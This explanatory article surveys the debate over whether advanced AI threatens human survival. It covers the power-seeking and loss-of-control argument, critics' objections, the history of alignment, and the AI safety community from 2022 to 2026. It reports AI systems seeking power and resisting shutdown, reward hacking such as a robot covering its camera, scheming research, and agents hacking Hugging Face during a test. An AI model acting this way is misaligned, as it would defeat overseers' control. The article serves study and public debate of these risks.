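# How the public and academics have received the claim that advanced AI threatens human survival

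## What it means to call AI an existential risk

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI could kill every human being or permanently take control of the future from humans. Alan Turing and other founders of computing raised versions of this worry in the mid-twentieth century, but few people outside a small research community gave it much thought until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within a year, newspapers, parliaments and pollsters had taken up the question, and hundreds of scientists and executives had signed a one-sentence statement that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many others think the worry is mistaken, a waste of attention, or a poor description of some other danger, and people on both sides often use the same words to mean different things.

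### Four terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term existential risk in 2002. As worded on the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* page, his definition covers any outcome that would annihilate intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world dictatorship that never ended would therefore count as well as extinction, as would a collapse from which civilisation never recovered.

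Researchers disagree about what counts as an existential risk. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys rival definitions, which differ over whether the loss is one of potential or of expected value, and over whether to judge it by humanity's prospects beforehand or by what actually happens. Everyday usage is even looser. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) finds that both believers and critics use "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" interchangeably. The paper proposes reserving "existential" mainly for extinction, since that is what most people in the debate discuss. But this leaves out a future in which people survive with no say over anything important, which is what many of the worried researchers have in mind.

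Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses a slightly stricter definition. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, he described it as AI "better than the best human at every mental task" and said that building it would most likely kill everyone on the planet. Few people make so strong a claim.

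Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. People who present AI chiefly as a threat to survival treat alignment as the problem on which survival depends. Yet misalignment comes in degrees. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but no cause for worry. The argument for existential risk requires much more drastic misalignment.

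The last term, p(doom), is a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. It began as half-joking shorthand on internet forums. Published figures range from below 0.01 percent (Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist) to above 99.9 percent (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). They are hard to compare because people attach them to different events and deadlines. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, by the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), cites the blogger Scott Alexander's estimates of between one in five and one in three that AI will extinguish humanity. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) estimated about 5 percent, which he raised to more than 10 percent a year later. His estimate includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, but only by 2070 and only from AI systems that seek power.

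### The argument in four steps

Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, contains one of the most careful versions of the argument. Its six premises reduce to four steps.

1. AI systems may come to exceed human ability. Carlsmith notes that a human brain has to fit inside a skull and that its neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, while a computer chip runs about ten million times faster. Firms and governments would also have strong incentives to build such systems.
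2. Their goals may differ from ours. Developers train a system by rewarding behaviour, and it can learn something other than what they had in mind. In one experiment researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.
3. Most goals give a system reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown. A system that someone has switched off achieves nothing, whatever its goal, and money, computing power and influence help with almost any project. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence.
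4. Humans could then lose control for good. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, Carlsmith observes, but it does not try to stop the people cleaning it. A capable system with conflicting goals would.

Carlsmith makes each of his six premises conditional on the ones before it, so the overall probability is the product of all six. Fairly mild disagreements about the premises can therefore produce a large disagreement about the result. Giving every premise 60 percent yields just under 5 percent overall, while giving every premise 80 percent yields about 26 percent.

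Doubters reject different steps of the argument. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, rejects step 1. In an interview, *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), he called superintelligence "a science-fiction term". He attributes to the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton the idea that engineers will reproduce the brain in silicon, copy it many times and pool what the copies learn, and he found none of it credible. The following month an AI system helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The result does not refute Jordan, because a machine can excel at proofs and still trail people elsewhere, but it has changed the debate. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes two schools that both expect enormous change. One expects something on the scale of the industrial revolution, with some work still left to humans for now.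 The other thinks superintelligence capable of destroying the world may be less than three years away.

Step 2 looks weak to people who have watched language models talk sensibly about ethics. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, said in a 2024 interview that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Thorstad offers some support for this view. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and had the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is decent evidence that the model understood the question, but weaker evidence about what a system will do when acting over many steps in pursuit of a reward. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running on much newer models hacked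 Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test.

Thorstad's main objection is to step 3. He separates three claims that writers on the subject often conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents would pursue power, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Only the last supports the conclusion, and it does not follow from the first. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. Pinker has long made a cruder version of the objection, mocking the idea that a clever tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Readers on the Alignment Forum, commenting on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, replied that he had missed the point, because step 3 requires only that power be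 useful to an AI, not that the AI lust for it. Their reply answers Pinker's objection but not Thorstad's. Thorstad has shown how much the argument must prove, but it is less clear that he has shown the danger is small, because Carlsmith needs only *some* deployed systems to seek power on a dangerous scale, while Thorstad disputes a claim about a wide range of them.

Others accept much of this but doubt step 4. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Reform AI Alignment*, expects that even a misaligned AI would need a stable power source, robust connections to the physical world and probably human allies before it posed much of an existential threat. LeCun trusts engineering to prevent such a threat. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the Hugging Face break-in was "totally preventable", because the agents did what OpenAI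 had asked of them inside badly designed enclosures. According to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (박, 2026), he added in Seoul later that month that AI improves gradually and in many fields at once, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear. A few philosophers accept all four steps but deny that the outcome would be a catastrophe, for instance because our machine successors might be wiser than we are. That view rarely comes up in public debate.

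### Loss of control, misuse and gradual erosion

The four steps describe loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses that phrase for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines the term more broadly, as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A single program that its owner could not switch off might meet the EU's definition but fall far short of the report's.

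Misuse is a different danger because a person intends the harm. Swoboda and colleagues cite researchers who repurposed an AI system for designing medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any now known. Steps 2 and 3 play no part in such a case, because the AI would help cause the harm by doing exactly what its user intended.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could gradually and permanently lose its influence even if no AI sought power and every system were well aligned with its designers' intentions. The paper starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. By its figures, wages make up around 60 percent of US economic output, and consumer spending drives about 70 percent of it. If AI does the work, money stops flowing mainly to workers,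 and firms that keep humans in charge lose out to firms that do not. A state funded by taxes on AI profits also has less reason to listen to its citizens.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this is technological determinism, which treats society as passively shaped by technology. He complains that the feedback loops in such scenarios only ever make matters worse and that the public slides towards disaster without resisting. In his view, people would notice, organise and resist. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that competition would displace those who resist, so the dispute depends on how strong collective action can be against market pressure.

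Distinguishing the three dangers helps in interpreting what people say about them. Someone who tells a pollster that AI might end humanity could be thinking of a rogue superintelligence, a terrorist using a chatbot, or humanity's gradual loss of influence. Critics can also refute one danger and believe they have refuted all three. LeCun's point that AI improves gradually, for example, counts against a sudden takeover but not against the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe, which assumes gradual improvement.

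### Communities and schools of thought

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders and forums that made existential risk from AI a field of study. Reboot, a magazine critical of the community, describes it as a small, vocal group of AI practitioners and academics within a broader coalition of effective altruists. The community has since gained a foothold in government institutes, universities and the leading AI companies.

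Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. It was an early source of money for AI safety, notably through Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Many effective altruists are drawn to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority, and many longtermists consider AI the greatest existential risk of this century. The four steps do not depend on longtermism, though, and if they are sound, even someone who cares only about people alive today has enough reason to worry.

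The AI ethics community studies bias, accountability, labour conditions and other problems with AI systems already in use. Timnit Gebru, one of its best-known researchers, sees talk of existential threats as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. After an open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) described an emerging "identity-based conflict" between people worried about present harms and people worried about future ones. The division is real, but many researchers belong to both groups or to neither.

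Political economists study how ownership, markets, labour and state power shape each other. When they hear the four steps, they are likely to ask who owns the AI systems, whose work the systems replace and which governments depend on them. Asking those questions can lead them to set aside the existential claim or to arrive at a different version of it.

### Rejecting, bracketing and reinterpreting

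Some critics, such as Jordan and LeCun, reject the claim as false or too improbable to take seriously. Others bracket it, meaning that they leave open whether it is true but say that it does not deserve attention now. The best-known form of bracketing is the distraction argument, which holds that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from harms AI already does. In the version that Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct, such talk increases investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates and turns the attention of companies and politicians to the future, and so it crowds out present harms. Because every premise concerns the effects of the talk, the argument could succeed even if AI did threaten human survival. Testing it requires looking at where attention and money go.

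Reinterpreting the claim means agreeing that there is a grave danger but attributing it to firms, states or markets instead of the machines' own goals. Kulveit and colleagues write as AI safety researchers, but their account is easy to read this way because competition causes most of the damage it describes.

One person can combine these responses, and many add a theory about motives. Jordan rejects the claim and also calls the companies' appeals for regulation "theater", a way to look virtuous and escape criticism from shareholders. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, thinks the common suspicions are all clearly false, including that companies want to advertise their products' power, distract from present harms or win rules that shut out smaller rivals. Even if he is wrong, a danger can be real when a company exaggerates it for profit.

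Each kind of evidence about these responses has different limits. Historians can use letters, speeches and company filings to establish who made the claim, when and in what words, but seldom whether they believed it. Analysing an argument shows which premise the conclusion depends on most, but not how many people accept it. Researchers who code news stories can measure how often journalists present AI as a threat to survival, but not what readers make of it. Poll answers may depend heavily on the wording of the question, and they are a poor guide to salience, meaning how high an issue ranks among the things people care about or vote on. Experiments that show randomly chosen groups different messages can isolate a message's effect on opinions, though they usually measure it within minutes rather than over years of news coverage. Surveys of AI researchers show the range of opinion among those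 who reply, but expertise in building AI does not make them proven forecasters of an event without precedent. Co-authorship records show who works with whom, but two groups that never publish together may be hostile to each other or may simply study different things.

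## How alignment came to be framed as a matter of survival

People feared that a machine might faithfully pursue the wrong goal decades before the problem was called "alignment". At first, this fear had little to do with extinction. A few writers, mostly outside mainstream computer science, connected the two ideas between the 1960s and 2014. After the release of a commercial chatbot, "alignment" also took on a second, much less alarming meaning.

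### Bottles, wars and the last invention

In December 1959 Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), lectured in Chicago on machines that learn. His best example was a draughts program that could beat its programmer after ten to twenty hours of training. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that such machines had already escaped their makers' complete control.

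Wiener worried most about speed. Given enough time, people could probably work out what any machine was doing, but by then the machine might have finished. A bottle factory owner who programmed his factory for maximum output could be bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that anyone who builds a machine too fast to interrupt should check beforehand that its goal is what people "really desire" and not "a colorful imitation of it".

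Norbert Wiener discussed survival mainly in his remarks on war. He argued that nobody could train a machine for nuclear war on real nuclear wars, because humanity would probably be dead before the machine had seen enough of them. It would have to learn from war games, and if the game's scoring differed from what the country wanted, the machine might choose a strategy that scored well but destroyed the nation.

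This is already close to the second step of the modern argument, that a system's goals may differ from ours. The third step, that most goals give a system reason to resist shutdown, is nearly absent. Wiener's war machine is quicker than its operators but does not fight them. He came closest in a short passage on slavery, observing that masters want slaves to be both clever and obedient but cannot fully have both. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* reads the essay as a warning that capable machines may question human control and try to reverse it. The slavery passage gives that reading some support, but most of the essay is about feedback and timing. People worried about AI also seem to have adopted Wiener partly in hindsight. *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a post on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the later debate took place, remarks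 on how strongly his themes overlap with the forum's own.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, saw human survival as a reason to build advanced AI soon. Good (1965) wrote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that the "survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Most of his paper concerns how the brain works and how engineers might imitate it.

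Later readers remember a different passage, which the science-fiction writer and mathematician Vinge quotes in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine could design a better one, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave people far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention humans needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Alignment researchers have since devoted careers to that proviso, which Good covered in half a sentence.

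### From friendly AI to machine-learning tasks

Around 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He wanted to build "friendly AI", a system whose goals would stay good for people even as it rewrote itself and became far more intelligent than they were. His project combined Wiener's problem, a machine with the wrong purpose, with Good's, a machine that can improve itself. If such a machine improves itself faster than anyone can react, its designers may never get to correct its purpose, and an ordinary design fault becomes a threat to everyone. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, many prominent researchers say Yudkowsky's writings, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, led them to enter the field.

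Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, gave the worry its best-known illustration in 2003: a superintelligent machine whose sole aim is to make paperclips turns the whole Earth into paperclips, people included. The instruction is no more foolish than the one in Wiener's bottle factory, but Wiener's owner suffers nothing worse than bankruptcy because the factory can only make bottles and he can switch it off once he notices the problem. Bostrom's machine can acquire whatever it needs and can foresee that someone will try to stop it. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued more generally that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, and that instrumental convergence makes most of those goals dangerous.

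Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, brought the problem into his discipline under the name "value alignment". Computer scientists had traditionally built machines to pursue a given objective as well as possible. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) describes the new aim as building systems that are "provably beneficial" and not merely optimal. Russell proposed machines that start out unsure what people want and learn it from their behaviour. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, because their attempt to do so is evidence that it has misunderstood them.

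The change from "friendliness" to "alignment" mattered because friendliness sounds like a character trait, whereas alignment is a relation between a machine's objective and a person's, which an engineer might hope to measure. Researchers could also work on alignment without believing in superintelligence. The term left open whether the machine should match the objectives of its users or of humanity as a whole, and political economists later accused the field of hiding political choices behind that ambiguity.

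*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, completed the move of philosophers' concerns about AI into machine learning. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits it with turning those concerns into a technical research agenda of five problems. The 2016 paper illustrates each problem with the example of a cleaning robot.

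- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because going round it would take longer.
- Reward hacking: it covers its own camera so that it sees no mess.
- Scalable oversight: it must learn to bin sweet wrappers but keep mobile phones, although its owner has no time to check every object.
- Safe exploration: it should try out new ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop into an electric socket.
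- Distributional shift: habits it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

None of these examples involves human extinction. Amodei and his colleagues thought that researchers could study such accidents productively without invoking superintelligent machines, and that extreme scenarios tended to make the discussion vague. A reader of Bostrom could see the vase example as a very small version of the paperclip disaster, but researchers could work on the problem it illustrated even if they thought Bostrom's argument was nonsense.

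### How a chatbot gave alignment a second meaning

After its first round of training, a language model predicts how a text will continue. Given a question, it may answer, or it may produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. To make such models useful, companies turned to reinforcement learning from human feedback. People mark which of two answers they prefer. The developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the language model until its answers score well. The method works partly because judging an answer is easier than writing one.

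Reinforcement learning from human feedback came from people who worried about safety. Paul Christiano and Amodei had both worked on *Concrete Problems*, and in 2017 they published an early version of the method with Jan Leike and three others. According to IBM's *What is superalignment?*, it was OpenAI's main method for aligning the GPT-3 and GPT-4 models behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT's fame spread an everyday sense of "aligned", which describes a model that follows instructions, refuses to help build a bomb and avoids insulting people.

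Failure in one sense means a chatbot is rude or makes something up, while failure in the other means everyone loses control of the future. Both senses fit the usual definition of alignment, so people can easily confuse them and take a polite chatbot as proof that alignment is nearly solved, or a rude one as the first sign of catastrophe. Either conclusion depends on a further assumption about how well behaviour in conversation predicts what a much more capable system would do when acting on its own.

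The laboratories linked the two by treating the everyday work as practice for the harder problem. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI that Amodei co-founded, put the idea in the title of a 2021 paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. OpenAI stated it most fully in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), warning that superintelligence might arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. The company said that existing methods depended on people supervising AI, and that people would not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves, "so our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence".

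If the method behind ChatGPT will not scale, it is not obvious what practising with it would teach. OpenAI's answer was to proceed in stages. A new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, would build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and let it take over much of the work. To align that first system, the team would use AI to help people judge other AI systems' answers, search automatically for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the models, and train some misaligned models to see whether its tests detected them. The researchers could study many of these questions on existing models. The plan still relied on lessons from weaker systems applying to stronger ones, but only from each stage to the next.

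OpenAI also kept the two kinds of work apart, leaving bias, misuse, disinformation and the safety of ChatGPT to other teams. The new team would have four years and a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. *OpenAI Is Hiring Researchers to Wrangle 'Superintelligent' AI* (Crouse, 2023) reported this as a fifth of OpenAI's total computing power, which overstated the promise because the company's supply was bound to grow.

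The team lasted about ten months. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024 after Sutskever, Leike and other safety researchers left, according to *What is superalignment?*, an explainer on a question-and-answer site. The team barely had time to try its approach, so its end is little evidence of whether the approach would have worked. But it does show how weak a public commitment of this kind can be, even one with a deadline and a budget.

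### How the community spreads its ideas

In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied how this way of thinking is passed on. They argue that overlapping circles interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one epistemic community, a group whose members share values and methods of producing knowledge. The study is qualitative, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of practice for the field, calls it an ethnography. An announcement of a talk by Ahmed at Princeton's centre for technology policy lists the four areas they examined: career advising and web forums, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

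Career advice and forums draw people into work on AI risk. The paper opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and decides to devote a career to the risks of AI. The student then takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading forum papers on how to make them safer. Forum members also decide who counts as an insider. Transformer reports that researchers must earn the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, and that working on alignment for a living is not enough.

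Forecasts give people numbers to quote about a disputed future. On Metaculus, a website where users post predictions, 154 forecasters gave a median date of 2031 for human-level AI, according to *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with safety experts. It reports a median of 2047 from the 1,714 respondents to a survey by the research group AI Impacts. The two questions may have defined human-level AI differently, but a newcomer who sees the Metaculus date first will find the matter much more urgent than one who starts with the survey.

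Research papers spread the ideas to people who never visit a forum. *Concrete Problems* is an obvious example, and benchmarks have the same effect. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) advises researchers that good datasets and benchmarks make a goal concrete and attract many other researchers. Someone with no opinion about extinction may therefore spend years on a problem that another researcher chose because of that risk.

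Prize competitions pay outsiders to take up the community's questions. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, the largest donor in the field, ran an AI Worldviews Contest for essays on when human-level AI would arrive and how likely it was to end in catastrophe. An essay could win by arguing that the risk was small, but entrants still had to answer the question as the funder posed it.

Ahmed explained the origins of the project in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. In 2022 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to these causes through his FTX Future Fund, and she wanted to see how the money would affect a community that was already close-knit and well placed. Some of it paid to release computer science professors from teaching a course. She said they regarded it as just another grant and did not ask about the ideas behind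 it. She also said that she and colleagues had seen forum users suggest playing down a project's links with effective altruism. That would be a failure of disclosure, though she did not say how common it was.

The study is convincing about how the ideas spread. It gives weaker evidence that the community is unusually closed, because Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to examine neighbouring groups closely, and most scientific fields also have their own jargon, gatekeepers and favourite funders. The origin of a belief also doesn't settle whether it is true. *Big Picture AI Safety* gives some evidence of disagreement inside the group. Of 17 experts interviewed between March 2023 and February 2024, seven accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI to some degree and two rejected it outright, which was more dissent than the interviewer had expected. But everyone in the sample took existential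 risk at least somewhat seriously, so the interviews show disagreement only among people who share that premise, which fits the account Ahmed and her colleagues give.

### All harms, or only catastrophes?

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider where that boundary should lie. They start from a simple definition, under which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Most safety researchers would probably accept this definition, but it includes research on biased algorithms, breaches of privacy and misinformation, which people in the field often treat as marginal or as somebody else's subject.

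The philosophers give examples of people using a narrower definition. MIRI explains its research by citing the danger that an AI system will have incentives that "catastrophically conflict" with what people want. The Alignment Forum's founders said they started it mainly because misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. In an influential 2021 paper, researchers from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI defined the field as making machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks" (long-tail risks are rare but extreme). A third definition treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which leaves out much of the theoretical work on power-seeking because that work has no engineering method to apply.

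Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broad definition on two grounds. First, it makes better sense of what safety researchers do. Most of them experiment on existing models, using tools that do not distinguish between large harms and small ones. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in its training data. Under the catastrophic definition, an experiment on a current model counts as safety research only if someone assumes, as OpenAI did in its superalignment plan, that its lessons will carry over to future systems. Two teams could therefore run similar experiments, and only the one that mentioned superintelligence would belong to the field.

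Their second argument is that, in practice, a community that ranked projects purely by how much harm they would prevent should prevent more harm than one that favoured catastrophes from the start. They anticipate the objection that work on catastrophes would suffer, and reply that it would lose only its automatic priority. They say it would still come first if it deserved to, but suspect that it often would not.

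This second argument is weaker than it looks. A group that always picks the most valuable project will do best almost by definition, but no real group can do that, and specialising in one danger may be a sensible division of labour. Whether people put extinction first also depends largely on how likely they think it is, whichever definition they use. Changing the definition has more effect on who attends the same conferences and sits on the same government panels, and the philosophers want companies to stop running separate "ethics" and "safety" teams and funders to support research that never mentions catastrophe. Even their broad definition largely leaves out questions that matter to critics, about who holds power and whether they hold it legitimately, on the grounds that these are not naturally questions about reducing harm.

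### Outside the universities

Critics and insiders describe the field similarly. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, describes a dynamic but insular community that has overlapping funders and developed mainly outside academia. Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), makes nearly all the same points but gives a more sympathetic account of how the field came to be this way.

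One reason is that universities did not want the subject. Until recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe", David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of models at Harvard, compared the suspicion to what people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Academics and company researchers still differ in outlook. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), academics described a culture of scepticism shaped by decades of broken promises about AI. Every participant from a leading company was actively engaging with the possibility of AI that automates AI research, the idea behind Good's intelligence explosion. Some of them admitted a selection effect, since strong believers tend to leave academia for the companies.

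Another reason is speed. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, said that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. A researcher who expects human-level AI within two years may see little point in waiting for reviewers. Universities also could not afford the computers, and US federal agencies had little interest in funding alignment, so researchers went to the companies or to non-profits funded by sympathetic donors.

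Some of the isolation was by choice, however. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside academia why they did not publish in the usual places, they said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were too busy, which is the only one of these reasons that has much to do with the urgency of the problem.

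Money for AI safety came from a few donors. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer. The second-largest private source is the Survival and Flourishing Fund of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, with about $152 million since 2019, according to the blogger bradleclerc in *Closing the Gap*. He adds that another donor, the Long-Term Future Fund, gets roughly half its money from Open Philanthropy, and he thinks the concentration is growing. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an analysis of grants and publications, finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as Britain, Canada, the EU and others set up institutes and programmes, and that investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups. The two accounts are compatible if private giving remains concentrated while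 its share of the total shrinks. Describing the field as dependent on one donor was fair for most of its history but is now out of date.

Personal ties between AI safety organisations, AI companies and funders are harder to reduce. METR, a non-profit that tests the leading companies' models, began as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Its founder and several of its researchers came from those companies, and it has hired people from effective altruist funding and careers organisations. Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, went on to lead safety at the US government's AI centre and is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer found that people mostly handle such conflicts in good faith. It also found that researchers in Berkeley and San Francisco, who often work, live and socialise together, can easily mistake shared opinion for established fact.

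Insiders acknowledge several problems in the field. Researchers in neighbouring fields complain that newcomers who study the inner workings of models ignore the existing literature and rediscover old methods. One group of scientists has compared research on scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, with attempts some fifty years ago to teach apes language, when hopeful researchers read too much into the animals' behaviour. A former OpenAI researcher, speaking anonymously, told Transformer that it was much easier to get approval for claims about how good AI would become than for claims about its downsides. If this single account is right, OpenAI's vetting of research papers did not fit the common suspicion that AI companies exaggerate the dangers to advertise their products.

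People interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* criticized the AI safety community for too much abstract theory, too little independent thought, long neglect of policy, and extreme views that put others off. Some said it had helped to start the race it feared by supporting the leading AI companies. There was no consensus. Several blamed MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available to reply. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* adds that a technical community warned of the danger before it had built a broad coalition to turn public anxiety into political action.

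Recruitment may also leave some people believing that AI is a grave danger without being able to say why, or without ever having met a strong argument against it. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, which an effective altruist first drafted in December 2022, points out that many people who run outreach programmes are not experts in machine learning or AI safety, and that they have more incentive to produce useful recruits than to check whether their arguments are sound.

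## How the claim entered public debate, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months later. Most of those users had encountered the idea of machines ending humanity only in films. The researchers and donors who took the idea seriously had built their field largely out of public view, but in the spring of 2023 some of them began to address a general audience.

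### 2023: open letters and a summit

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No laboratory did so, though more than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Steve Wozniak of Apple, and Elon Musk, who had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month. The signatories also raised propaganda and lost jobs, but the question people remembered was whether to build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

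Some people who now want to slow AI, including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, still think the letter came too early. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could barely act in the world or deceive anybody, he argues, so studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Eliezer Yudkowsky, by contrast, wrote in TIME magazine a week after the letter appeared that six months was far too little, and that governments should shut down all large training runs and be willing to bomb a rogue data centre.

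Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, which the New York Times reported on 1 May, probably did more to make the worry respectable. He had helped invent the methods behind modern AI, and he left so that he could talk freely about its risks. He told the newspaper he had once thought general AI was decades away but no longer thought so. Lichtenberg (2026), in the Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, gives Hinton's odds of a catastrophe as 10 to 20 percent.

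On 30 May another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and named pandemics and nuclear war as comparable dangers. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Unlike the March letter, it did not ask anyone to stop doing anything. It also did not explain how extinction would come about, so people worried about engineered viruses could sign it alongside people worried about rogue superintelligence. That made the statement easy to agree with and quote, but a signature reveals little about what the signatory expected to happen.

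Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the May statement to the European Parliament in September and proposed an international panel of scientists on AI, modelled on the one for climate change. In November Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, hosted a summit at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but it did not use the word "extinction". Governments had accepted a weaker claim than the one in the May statement, and it covered misuse as well as loss of control.

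Timnit Gebru and her co-authors, whose work the pause letter had cited, objected within days that the letter ignored harms people were already suffering. In June the journal Nature ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which also complained that company executives were dominating the discussion.

In Techdirt's *2024*, a fiercely critical look back at 2023 and 2024, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt describes 2023 as a panic promoted by a few campaigners with money from a few rich effective altruists. She links alarming remarks to the speakers' later prominence. Connor Leahy, head of the start-up Conjecture, said he did not expect humanity to survive the century, and "next thing you know" he was on CNN and addressing the House of Lords. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute predicted a planet without humans and later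 spoke in Congress. But the order of events does not show that the remarks led to the invitations. ChatGPT and Hinton had already alarmed many legislators, who would have sought out people like Leahy and Tegmark.

### 2024: the backlash and SB 1047

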